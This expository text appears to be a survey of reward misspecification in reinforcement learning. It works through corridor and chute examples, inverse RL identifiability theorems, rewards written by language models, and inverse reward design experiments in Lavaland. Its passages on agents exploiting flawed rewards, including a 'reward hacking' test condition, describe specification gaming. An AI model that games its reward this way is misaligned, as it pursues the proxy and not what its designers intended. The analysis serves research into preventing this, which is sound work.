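Designers often fail to separate shaping from the reward that defines the task, even where mistakes would be dangerous. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They were confident that 13 of them had shaped their rewards, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

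Eight of those 13 were among the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied in detail. None of the eight explained which rewards expressed the goal and which were hints, or guaranteed that the hints were safe.

Knox and colleagues then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten detailed publications gave enough information to calculate both returns, and in seven of those nine, the crash had the higher return.

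Suppose a car earns 1 for each kilometre of a 40-kilometre trip and loses 10 for a crash. Crashing halfway is then worth 20 − 10 = 10, which is more than the 0 for staying parked, because the rewards for progress add up to more than the penalty.

A larger penalty puts the two in the right order, but the reward can still favour driving when the car crashes far too often. With a penalty of 100, a successful trip is worth 40 and a crash halfway is worth −80. Two successful trips make up for one crash, so this reward favours driving over parking for any car that covers more than 100 kilometres per crash. Knox and colleagues calculated the same break-even distance for the nine published rewards and compared it with US accident statistics. Even the strictest of the nine favours driving over parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as they estimated a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old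 would.

Knox and colleagues calculated these figures by adding up rewards without discounting, which they consider correct for trips that end, although nearly all the publications discounted during training. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game. The estimate for drunk teenagers is also rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error.

Knox and colleagues distinguish the true reward, which defines the goal, from penalties used to aid training. They use this distinction to answer the argument that crash penalties should be mild because an untrained policy crashes constantly and a realistic penalty would teach it never to move. A designer can put the realistic penalty in the true reward, then start training with a smaller one and raise it as the car improves. Training can also start from a policy that already drives fairly well.

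All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error. This is probably why the review found no obvious loopholes like the one in the bicycle example. A designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward, but a tolerance for rare crashes is much harder to notice by watching.

### Rewards written by language models

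Language models now write many reward functions, and research finds that they have trouble with the same step. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked Gemini 3 to write rewards for setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and controlling self-driving cars on a motorway. Each task had two reference rewards that represented different goals. In the condition that gave Gemini the most help, another model read the reference reward's code and wrote a detailed description for Gemini to work from.

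They then ranked 500 runs by the written reward and by the reference, and calculated the rank correlation. The table also gives results for their own method, EARS, in which language models first choose a few measurable features, such as the number of patients in critical condition. A model given the same description then compares pairs of imagined runs, and an algorithm finds the weights that fit the model's choices.

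| Goal | Reward written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin: minimise health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: reduce cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: balance speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: maximise speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Pandemic: strict, steady lockdown | 0.58 | 0.71 |

For the remaining goal, which balanced lockdown rules against infections, the directly written reward was also poorly aligned. The contrast is clearest in the traffic results, where Gemini wrote a perfect reward when only speed mattered but a poor one when it had to weigh speed against distance. Each figure is an average of three attempts, and in some cases the results varied a lot.

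EARS describes each imagined run by the total of each feature over the whole run, so the model compares accumulated outcomes and does not have to assign a reward to each step. This may partly explain why EARS does better, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this.

A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a good optimal policy. The 500 runs came from agents training on the reference reward, which doesn't push them to exploit loopholes in another reward. If Alice's bonus were tested on runs by robots learning to deliver, few of those runs might show a robot waiting in cell 2 for long. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose rank correlation partly because training agents in these simulators takes a lot of computation and finding an optimal policy is infeasible.

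When training takes little compute, a program can test each reward function and improve it. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a reward function as code, trains a simulated robot with it and reports the score to the model. On hard tasks, early reward functions often score close to zero. The program keeps all the attempts in a tree and chooses which to develop further. The model can adjust an attempt's weights, add or remove terms, combine it with a successful attempt or try something different. Across 17 tasks involving walking and handling objects, the system outperformed earlier methods based on language models.

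This automates trial and error, with the same strengths and weaknesses as doing it by hand. The search rejects any reward that visibly fails on the task metric, so it would reject Alice's bonus if the robot learned to wait. But the score depends on one learning algorithm and a fixed amount of training. A robot that has not yet learned that waiting yields more reward may deliver every parcel in the test, then stop delivering after more training with the same reward.

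## Why a reward that works in one environment can fail in another

With more training, the robot would expose the flaw in Alice's bonus, because the flaw shows up in the corridor where she tests it. Other flaws stay hidden however long the robot trains there. Compare two rewards for the three-cell corridor at γ = 0.9:

- *Delivery reward*: 1 for entering the cell with the delivery point, 0 otherwise.
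- *Step-right reward*: 0 for choosing to go right, −1 for any other action.

Under the step-right reward, a robot that always goes right has a return of 0, and any other action makes the return negative. Right/right is therefore the only policy that is best in both cells, as it is under the delivery reward. Anyone who watches an optimal robot deliver parcels here has no way of telling which reward Alice wrote. The difference appears only when something changes:

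| Change | Optimal robot, delivery reward | Optimal robot, step-right reward |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery point moves to the left end | goes left and delivers | pushes against the right-hand wall for ever |
| Someone reverses the controls, so "right" moves the robot left | chooses "left" and delivers | chooses "right" and pushes against the left-hand wall for ever |
| γ falls to 0 | may do anything in cell 1 | goes right and delivers |

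The delivery reward copes with the first two changes but not with the third, and the step-right reward does the opposite.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define equivalence between rewards only relative to an environment, including its discount factor. Two rewards can be equivalent because they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter definition, because they put all policies in the same order. The two rewards above have the same optimal policy but order other policies differently. Standing still in cell 1 and pacing between cells 1 and 2 both have a return of 0 under the delivery reward, but −10 and about −4.7 respectively under the step-right reward.

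Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of three operations turns one into the other: multiplying by a positive number, potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average. Shaping depends on the discount factor γ, and the average depends on the transition probabilities. Two rewards that rank all policies the same way in one environment can therefore rank them differently in another.

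All of this concerns which policies are optimal under a reward. A separate problem is that a trained policy can fail in a new environment even when the reward is good.

### States the reward never had to judge

A new environment may contain states for which nobody chose a reward, such as lava that was absent during training, but the reward function will still return a value for them.

Suppose Alice relies on a penalty of 0.1 per step to get the robot to cell 3, and her code returns 0 for any state it doesn't recognise. Someone then opens a storeroom next to cell 1. The robot receives −0.1 for entering it and 0 for each step it stays there, for a return of −0.1, while delivery has a return of −0.19. An optimal robot now enters the storeroom and stays there. This happens because the default of 0 is the highest value in the reward function. If Alice had used the delivery reward instead, the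 same default would have done no harm.

A reward learned from data has no visible default to check. Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible when the reachable states of the old and new environments differ greatly, because the learned reward then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is its tendency to fill gaps one way rather than another.

Such gaps can exist even without new rooms. An optimal demonstrator visits only some of the states it could reach. Skalse and colleagues show that its runs barely constrain the reward in the other states, which only has to be low enough that the demonstrator would not do better by going there. For example, a robot that starts in cell 2 and always delivers at once never shows what it would do in cell 1.

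### A goal that moves

In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox asks the audience to design a reward for a grid in which the agent should reach a goal in the shortest average time. One candidate gives 0 for an action towards the goal and −1 for any other action, so the return is minus the number of wrong actions. The familiar reward of −1 per step instead makes the return minus the time taken. Knox labels the first candidate misaligned and asks what happens if the goal moves, or if the designer was wrong about which actions lead to it.

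Whether the reward still works after the goal moves depends on how the designer stores it. A program that recalculates the goal's direction each time will keep giving 0 to the correct actions. But the exercise requires a number for each action in each cell, and a list of those numbers will still favour actions that lead to the goal's old position.

The delivery reward has the same weakness if Alice ties it to cell 3 instead of the delivery point, so the state has to record where that point is. Moving the goal then puts the robot in states it has never seen, as the storeroom did. But a rule about the outcome already covers these states correctly, because delivering a parcel means the same thing at either end of the corridor.

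A list of correct actions is the solution for one layout. If the designer made a mistake in working it out, an agent trained on the reward will learn the mistake, even in the original layout. Knox sums up the advice as "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Scoring states instead of actions does not ensure that a reward follows this advice. The participants in Booth and colleagues' study scored states, and many of their rewards still failed in some layouts.

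### Advantage mistaken for reward

Something very like the step-right reward can also come out of a standard learning method. The optimal advantage of an action is the return from taking it once and then acting optimally, minus the optimal value of the state:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

It measures how much the action costs compared with the best one available. For the delivery reward at γ = 0.9, the advantages are:

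| | Right | Stay | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.19 |

As in the step-right reward, going right gets 0 and everything else gets a negative number.

Algorithms that learn rewards from people's choices between clips usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* argues that people prefer the clip with lower regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. In one of its examples, each step gives a reward of −1 and both clips last two steps, so both totals are −2. One clip follows an optimal path and has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4. The usual model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, although most would surely pick the optimal path.

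In Marklund and colleagues' model, people give a clip credit for ending in a promising position. People who judge by regret also consider how promising the position was at the start. If people do judge by regret, an algorithm that fits their choices by adding up a number for each step will recover the advantages, and its user will mistake them for rewards.

Mistaking the advantage function for the reward can be harmless in the original environment. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage, so no policy can earn more than 0. The policies that earn 0 from every state are the ones that always pick a best action, and these are also the optimal policies under the true reward.

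The discount factor also stops affecting which behaviour is optimal. The optimal value of every state is now 0, so the future adds γ × 0 to the value of an action whatever γ is. This is why the step-right robot still delivers at γ = 0. However, advantages calculated at γ = 0.9 preserve the behaviour that was best at 0.9, so if Alice later changes γ because she has changed her mind about delay, an optimal robot will still behave the same way.

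The paper uses this point to explain a puzzling choice in how language models are trained. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT trained them on human comparisons and treated each reply as if nothing came after it, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0 in the middle of a conversation. This choice is hard to justify if the numbers learned from the comparisons are rewards, but it makes no difference if they are advantages.

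Estimated advantages may contain an error that matters even in the original environment. Adding a constant to every step doesn't change the comparison between two equally long clips, so we can't infer the constant from people's choices. Suppose all the numbers in the table are 0.2 too high. Prompt delivery then has a return of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38, but staying in cell 1 earns 0.11 per step, for a return of 1.1, so the optimal robot never delivers.

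To test how often such errors matter, the paper compared two agents in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. One agent treated the estimates as rewards, and the other chose the action with the highest estimate. Their performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, two facts correctly predicted which agent did better: whether an agent could collect a positive total by going round in a loop, and whether the right behaviour was to finish or to keep going. Adding clips that continue after an episode has ended, with every further step worth 0, moves the estimates towards the correct level.

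If the goal moves, though, even exact advantages fail in the same way as the step-right reward. This may seem surprising, because the advantages are the true reward plus potential shaping, with the optimal values as the potential, and shaping is supposed to be safe whatever the transition probabilities are.

*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) explains why a reward can fail when the transitions change. The shaping term γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) has to use the state the agent actually reaches. A reward that stores one number per state and action includes a shaping term calculated from the old environment's next state.

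With reversed controls, choosing "right" in cell 1 makes the robot hit the wall but still earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, as if it had reached cell 2. If the reward instead depended only on the robot's cells before and after each step, staying in cell 1 would earn 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. An optimal robot would then choose "left" and deliver the parcel.

### Altered transition probabilities

Making the reward depend on the next state solves that problem but creates another. Suppose a robot can drop a parcel down a chute, which sends it to tray X or tray Y with equal probability and ends the episode. One reward function gives 0 for either tray, and another gives +10 for X and −10 for Y. Dropping the parcel has an expected reward of 0 under both functions, so if the robot can instead hand the parcel to a person for a reward of 1, both make that the optimal choice.

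Now someone bumps the chute, and 60% of parcels land in tray X. Under the second function, using the chute is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2

so an optimal robot starts using it. Under the first function, the chute is still worth 0 and the robot still hands the parcel over.

A smaller increase in probability has the same effect if the rewards are larger. At 51/49, rewards of +100 and −100 also average +2. In general, rewards of k and −k average 2dk when the probability of tray X rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + d.

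One can even choose the new average in advance. To make it equal some number L at 60/40 while keeping it at 0 at 50/50, let x and y be the rewards for the two trays and solve

0.5x + 0.5y = 0
0.6x + 0.4y = L

The solution is x = 5L and y = −5L. Such equations have a solution whenever the probabilities have changed at all. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so two different sets can't be multiples of each other, which means the two equations are consistent.

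Skalse and colleagues generalize this to a theorem by repeating the calculation for every state and action. For any reward R₁, any old and new transition probabilities, and any target number for each state and action, there is a reward R₂ that has the same average as R₁ for every action in the old environment. In the new environment, the average of R₂ equals the target wherever the probabilities differ. If they differ for every state and action, R₂ can encode any task that a reward can encode in the new environment. It can also encode no task there. If R₁ is the delivery reward and every target is 0, R₂ matches R₁ in the old environment but acts as the all-zero reward in the new one.

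The theorem is a serious limit on inverse reinforcement learning, because moving reward between next states in this way doesn't change the value of any action. Data that depend only on those values, including the behaviour of an optimal agent, will fit R₁ and R₂ equally well, no matter how much is collected. Skalse and colleagues mention the common practice of learning in a simulation whose dynamics differ slightly from those of the real world.

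Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value without affecting behaviour. No action in the corridor moves the robot two cells at once, so the reward for going from cell 1 straight to cell 3 could be −1,000. That reward would start to matter if the floor became slippery and the robot could slide two cells.

A slippery floor is also the example in Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A robot moves on a grid whose edges wrap round. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other three actions slip in the same way. Here is a pair of rewards that shows the effect:

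| Move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| straight right | +1 | −1 |
| diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| straight left | −1 | +1 |
| diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under A, and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under B. A and B also give equal averages for each of the other actions. On a dry floor, the robot never moves diagonally, so A rewards going right and B rewards going left.

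### How small a change is enough

Skalse and Abate test whether a reward learned in a good simulation will be nearly right in the real world by measuring the distance between two rewards in a given environment. The distance ranges from 0, if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. If the distance is small, optimising one reward instead of the other can cause only a small loss in that environment.

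They prove that if the transition probabilities change at all, even in a single state, the rewards that fit the old behaviour can be at a distance of 1 from each other in the new environment. The same holds for any change in the discount factor γ, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes. If they don't, the agent never has to choose between a small reward now and a large one later, so γ doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

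The corridor shows how a tiny change in γ can matter so much. Take the delivery reward at γ = 0.9 and shape it with a potential of 100 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere. Moving from cell 1 to cell 2 now earns 0.9 × 100 = 90, and delivering from cell 2 earns 1 − 100 = −99. Prompt delivery has a return of

90 + 0.9 × (−99) = 0.9

exactly as it did without shaping. At γ = 0.91, the return becomes 90 + 0.91 × (−99) = −0.09. Staying in cell 1 for ever has a return of 0, so the optimal robot never sets off. With a potential of X in cell 2, the error is (0.9 − γ) × X, and a large enough X makes up for any small difference in γ.

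The same weakness affects reward learning when the environment stays the same but the researcher has misjudged it. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), considers a person who discounts by one factor and an algorithm that assumes another. However close the two factors are, there is no guaranteed bound below 0.5 on the distance between the learned reward and the true one. An error in the assumed transition probabilities has the same consequence. Misjudging the discount factor is a practical concern because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Misjudging how randomly the person chooses between actions is harmless in the standard models because it only rescales the learned reward.

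These are worst cases. To end up with 90 and −99, an algorithm would have to choose them over 0 and 1, which explain the behaviour just as well. Skalse and Abate point out that if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm looks for simple rewards, a method may only need to be reliable on simple rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* likewise suggests limiting the candidates to a set that contains no such pairs of rewards, although the true reward then has to be in the set. The theorems rule out a guarantee from behaviour alone, but they don't show how often learned rewards fail in practice.

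### Changing only the starting position

Most guarantees still hold if only the robot's starting position changes. A policy that is optimal in the textbook sense is best from every state, so it remains optimal wherever the robot starts. Skalse and Abate also show that, at a fixed γ, potential shaping preserves the order of policies for any distribution of starting positions and, if the reward assigns a number to each transition, for any transition probabilities.

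The three operations that preserve the order of policies don't depend on the starting state. So if two rewards order all policies the same way from one starting state, they also do so from any other, provided that the agent could reach every state from the first. This guarantee doesn't cover a reward inferred from a few demonstrations if the new starting state is one the demonstrator never visited.

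### Rewards that depend only on states

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues relies on moving reward between next states, so it doesn't apply when the reward can't depend on the next state. A reward that depends on the state and the action is still risky because of the built-in shaping that Luo and colleagues describe. Two earlier methods, AIRL and f-IRL, therefore assume that the true reward depends only on the state.

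This helps, but the chute shows that it isn't always enough. Suppose the two trays are states with their own rewards, either 0 and 0 or +10 and −10. At 50/50, an optimal robot still behaves identically in both cases. Its behaviour could differ if it could choose between the trays somewhere, because it would prefer X under the second pair of rewards and be indifferent under the first. A reward on states is therefore more likely to transfer if the original environment offers such choices.

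The true reward must also depend on states alone. Alice's penalty of 0.1 for moving left, which she used to discourage pacing, depends on the action. A designer can solve this by adding the last action to the state. Skalse and colleagues point out that a researcher learning a reward from data may not be able to do the same, because the data may not include the extra information this requires.

Luo and colleagues try to avoid relying on the assumption. Like GAIL, their method derives rewards from a neural network called a discriminator, which compares the agent with an expert. Two other networks encode each state and action before the discriminator receives them, and training pushes these encoders to discard information that would help predict the next state. The discriminator therefore has little information it could use to build shaping into the reward.

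They also combine versions of the discriminator from different stages of training. The final version has mostly learned to assess agents almost as good as the expert and may no longer assess beginners accurately, so it is a poor reward for training a new agent from scratch. In four simulated robotics tasks with altered dynamics, the resulting rewards agreed better with the true rewards than those of competing methods, and agents trained on them earned higher returns. These results are encouraging but don't guarantee that the method will work on other tasks.

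### Watching the same agent in several environments

Another remedy is to gather data from more than one environment. Suppose a researcher can work out the average reward for using the chute and finds that it is 0 at both 50/50 and 60/40. The two equations then have only one solution, x = y = 0, which rules out the pair +10 and −10. With three trays, the researcher would need three suitably different sets of probabilities.

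According to Luo and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed that one can recover the true reward by changing the transition probabilities at will and watching the expert each time. Luo and colleagues consider this too demanding for most applications. Cao and colleagues' result requires less control, but it needs two discount factors or sufficiently different environments.

When data are limited, x − y is harder to estimate accurately if the environments are similar. If the probability of tray X rises by d between environments, the average reward changes by d × (x − y), so the researcher estimates x − y by dividing the observed change by d. An error of 0.1 in the observed change becomes an error of 10 in the estimate when d is 0.01, but 0.25 when d is 0.4.

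Expert demonstrations are expensive, so it helps to choose carefully which environments to collect them in. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present a method that first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks the dynamics in which further demonstrations should reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove how much data is enough for the reward to transfer to any dynamics, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available. In their experiments, the method needed far fewer demonstrations to learn a transferable reward.

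## Reading a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted

In the storeroom example, Alice's code returned 0 for the storeroom only because she had never thought about storerooms. She had chosen the penalty of 0.1 per step deliberately and watched its effect in the corridor. A robot that knew this could trust the penalty more than the 0. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method that leaves the written reward unchanged but changes how the robot uses it. The robot treats the written reward as an observation, made with a particular training environment in mind, and works out which true rewards could have led the designer to write it.

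People interpret language in a similar way. If somebody says some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all are, because the speaker could just as easily have said "all".

### From the proxy back to the true reward

In this model, the designer considers the proxy rewards she could write and looks for the one that produces the behaviour with the highest true return in training. *RDA* automates this kind of search. In inverse reward design, the robot is given the proxy and infers the true reward from it.

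To do this, it needs an assumption about designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in training, as judged by the true reward:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the proxy's behaviour in training)

β measures how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks one of the best. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so getting a probability requires dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the proxies she could have written.

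Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate true reward. The rewards here are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass. If w is a candidate's list of weights and φ̃ lists the average feature counts of the proxy's behaviour in training, then w·φ̃ is that behaviour's expected true return, and

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before the robot sees the proxy. Z(w) is the sum over all possible proxies. Without Z(w), a candidate that gave every behaviour a high return would look likely whatever the designer wrote.

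The proxy's numbers affect the result only through the behaviour they produce in training. If the training map has no lava, every proxy produces a lava count of 0, so the candidate's lava weight drops out of the formula and the robot keeps its prior about lava. The same is true of Alice's storeroom.

### Two ways to approximate the sum

Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Sample-Z approximates it by drawing a limited number of proxies, planning for each and adding up the results. It also counts w itself among the proxies. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that including w helps because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and optimising w produces the behaviour that scores highest under w.

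MaxEnt-Z replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all possible trajectories, raised to the power β. This is equivalent to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would have behaved in training under the proxy, treats this behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and looks for rewards that explain the demonstrations.

People can sometimes write a reward for a task they can't demonstrate. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints. Nobody could control its motors by hand, but a person can write an objective and let a planner find the movement.

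### Planning with several possible rewards

The robot now has many possible rewards and has to choose one course of action. If it maximises the expected return, it plans with the average of those rewards, and its uncertainty has no effect.

Suppose the robot in the corridor thinks each step in the storeroom could be worth −1, 0 or 1, with equal probability, and takes Alice's penalty as correct. With γ = 0.9, entering the storeroom and staying there has a return of −9.1, −0.1 or 8.9. The average, −0.1, is higher than the −0.19 for delivery, so the robot still doesn't deliver. In an AXRP podcast interview (2021), Hadfield-Menell makes the same point about lava, which, as far as the robot knows, could be a magic carpet that takes it straight to the gold.

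Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample rewards from its posterior (the probabilities it assigns to possible rewards after seeing the proxy) and plan for the worst of them. The storeroom's worst case is −9.1, so the robot delivers the parcel.

Worst-case planning can fail because the inference can't determine whether a constant has been added to a whole reward function. Suppose reward 1 gives outcome A a value of 1 and outcome B a value of 0, and reward 2 does the opposite. If reward 1 adds 5 to both outcomes, the worst case is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the robot picks B. If reward 2 adds the 5 instead, the robot picks A. Hadfield-Menell says on AXRP that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" for this reason.

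The remedy is to choose a reference behaviour and give it the same value under every sampled reward. If the reference is staying in the starting state, a very uncertain robot will stay there. If it is the average behaviour from training, the robot will try to repeat that. The designer therefore still has to specify what the robot should do when it is very uncertain about the reward.

### The Lavaland experiments

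Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with robots that used Sample-Z or MaxEnt-Z and planned for the worst case, in four conditions:

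| Condition | What the robot senses | What goes wrong in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | an indicator for each terrain, including lava | the proxy's weight on lava is arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | two sensors that agree in training | lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell | lava produces unfamiliar numbers |
| Classifier features | a classifier's verdict of dirt, grass or target | the classifier has no category for lava |

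In the last two conditions, the proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For raw observations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of these three terrains.

The experiments measured the fraction of runs that entered lava. Inverse reward design lowered this fraction compared with literal optimisation in the first two conditions, and it avoided lava reliably when simple indicators identified the terrain. Results with raw observations were similar, even though nobody had built a lava detector. All the robots did much worse with classifier features. Any lava cell that the classifier mistook for the target attracted the robot that optimised the reward literally, and the classifier also made the inference harder.

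In a preliminary comparison, taking the worst case separately at each time step worked much better than taking it once for the whole trajectory, probably because a single sampled reward rarely contains a bad value for every terrain at once. The best reference point was the average behaviour from training, which suits a test where the robot can usually find a similar route.

These results show that the method can detect and avoid unfamiliar terrain. They are weaker evidence that it does the task, because a robot that never moved would also have stayed out of the lava. Also, no person designed the proxies in the first two conditions; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew them at random.

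### What an all-zero proxy tells the robot

Suppose Alice writes a reward that is zero everywhere. Under the method's assumptions, she expects the robot to choose each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(proxy return), so she expects all trajectories to be equally likely.

In an example with two outcomes, A and B, Alice prefers A by 1, prefers B by 1, or is indifferent. The robot assigns each possibility a prior probability of one third. Alice can write a proxy reward that always leads to A, one that always leads to B, or the zero proxy, which leads to each half the time.

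If she prefers A, the three proxies have true returns of 1, 0 and 0.5. At β = 2, the probability that she writes the zero proxy is

e¹ / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 11.11 = 0.245

It is the same if she prefers B. If she is indifferent, all three proxies are equally good and the probability is 1/3. The posterior probability of indifference is therefore

0.333 / (0.333 + 0.245 + 0.245) = 0.41

At β = 10, the probability that she writes the zero proxy despite preferring A falls to e⁵/(e¹⁰ + e⁵ + 1) = 0.0067:

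| β | P(zero proxy), prefers A or prefers B | P(zero proxy), indifferent | Posterior on indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.333 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.333 | 0.96 |

So a zero reward is strong evidence that the designer doesn't mind which outcome she gets if she is careful, but almost no evidence if she is careless. A careful designer who preferred A could easily have written a proxy that led to it. Weak preferences are harder to rule out, because the strength of the evidence depends only on β times the strength of the preference. If the possible preferences had strength 0.1 instead of 1, the posterior probability of indifference at β = 10 would be 0.35.

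The result also depends on which other rewards she could have written. If zero had been her only option, the posterior would stay at one third for each possibility. If she knew that the robot broke ties in favour of A, the zero proxy would be evidence that she wanted A. At β = 2, the posterior would then be 0.52 for A, 0.37 for indifference and 0.12 for B.

The approximation also affects the posterior. MaxEnt-Z gives a posterior on indifference of 0.39 at β = 2 and only 0.62 at β = 10. It treats the zero proxy as ten demonstrations, half of them leading to A. In this model, a demonstrator who preferred A by 1 would choose it only 73% of the time, so an even split from such a demonstrator wouldn't be very surprising.

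This inference doesn't determine which outcome the robot should choose. Preferences for A and for B remain equally likely, so both outcomes have the same expected value, and every policy is still optimal for a robot that maximises expected value. A robot that plans for the worst case, with its training behaviour as the reference, would keep tossing a coin, because the toss is worth 0 under all three possible preferences, while A and B are each worth −0.5 in the worst case. The inference also covers only the outcomes available in training, so the robot can't use Alice's zero to evaluate a third outcome that appears later.

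### When the assumptions fail

Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy reward worked in training. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell describes this as assuming that the designer has revised the reward until the behaviour suits the environment. Alice's bonus for cell 2 did not work, so the method would take the robot's endless waiting there as evidence that she wanted it to wait. Many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote rewards that worked only in some layouts. The method can allow for this kind of mistake if the experts had tested their rewards in those layouts. But its model treats errors as random, and a habit of scoring single states is a systematic error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors to future work.

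Automated design fits the assumption better, because a program that keeps the highest-scoring reward has checked the behaviour that reward produces and can record exactly which environment it used.

The robot must also know what the training environment contained, because rewards that are equivalent there may not be equivalent elsewhere. If it wrongly believes the training map had lava, it will take a proxy reward with no lava penalty as evidence that lava is harmless. *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* simulates a similar error in a grid with lava, where the robot is wrong about which paths a person could take. If the person can't move diagonally but the robot thinks they can, it may mistake a forced detour for a preference.

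*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment. If the proxy were also independent of the training environment, inverse reward design couldn't use that environment as context for interpreting the proxy.

The inference also assumes that the true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use linear rewards, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes as a common simplification in reward learning. If Lavaland described each terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent the true reward well. The robot wouldn't necessarily detect the problem. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ran a version of the inference that assumed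 a linear reward when the true one was quadratic. The robot became confident about the reward but performed badly in new environments.

Even when these assumptions hold, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. One can object that the robot should maximise expected return, and that planning for the worst assumes without evidence that surprises are usually bad. Hadfield-Menell largely accepts this description, but defends risk aversion as a simple way to include prior knowledge about catastrophes without specifying it exactly. That defence is reasonable for a robot near lava but much less so where unfamiliar things are mostly harmless.

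*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) discusses "blindness to success", where a robot ignores its goal and stays in states it considers safe. If the penalty on uncertainty is high enough, the robot could even choose an action known to be harmful over a good action with an uncertain reward.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, also objects that predictability seems valuable in a powerful system, and he finds a text editor that does exactly what he types more predictable than a search engine that guesses what he means. Hadfield-Menell replies that, for complex tasks, a predictable system is often predictably bad. He also notes that a designer who realises something is missing from the training environment can add it. For example, Alice could put a storeroom next to the corridor and see what the robot does.

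### Asking the designer more questions

A robot can ask about what it doesn't understand instead of avoiding it. In an example from Mindermann and colleagues, Alice wants an assistant that books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her reward penalises only price and layovers, but the assistant correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight in training, so she never notices that she forgot about overnight flights. Inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight was the best one available.

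In their method, Alice chooses between a few reward functions, picked to make her answer as informative as possible. In one question, the first reward leads to a $6 overnight flight and the second to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but she chooses the second, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight. A perfect designer asked for the best of five possible rewards can give only five different answers, but comparing the rewards in pairs can reveal her full ranking, which has 120 possible orders.

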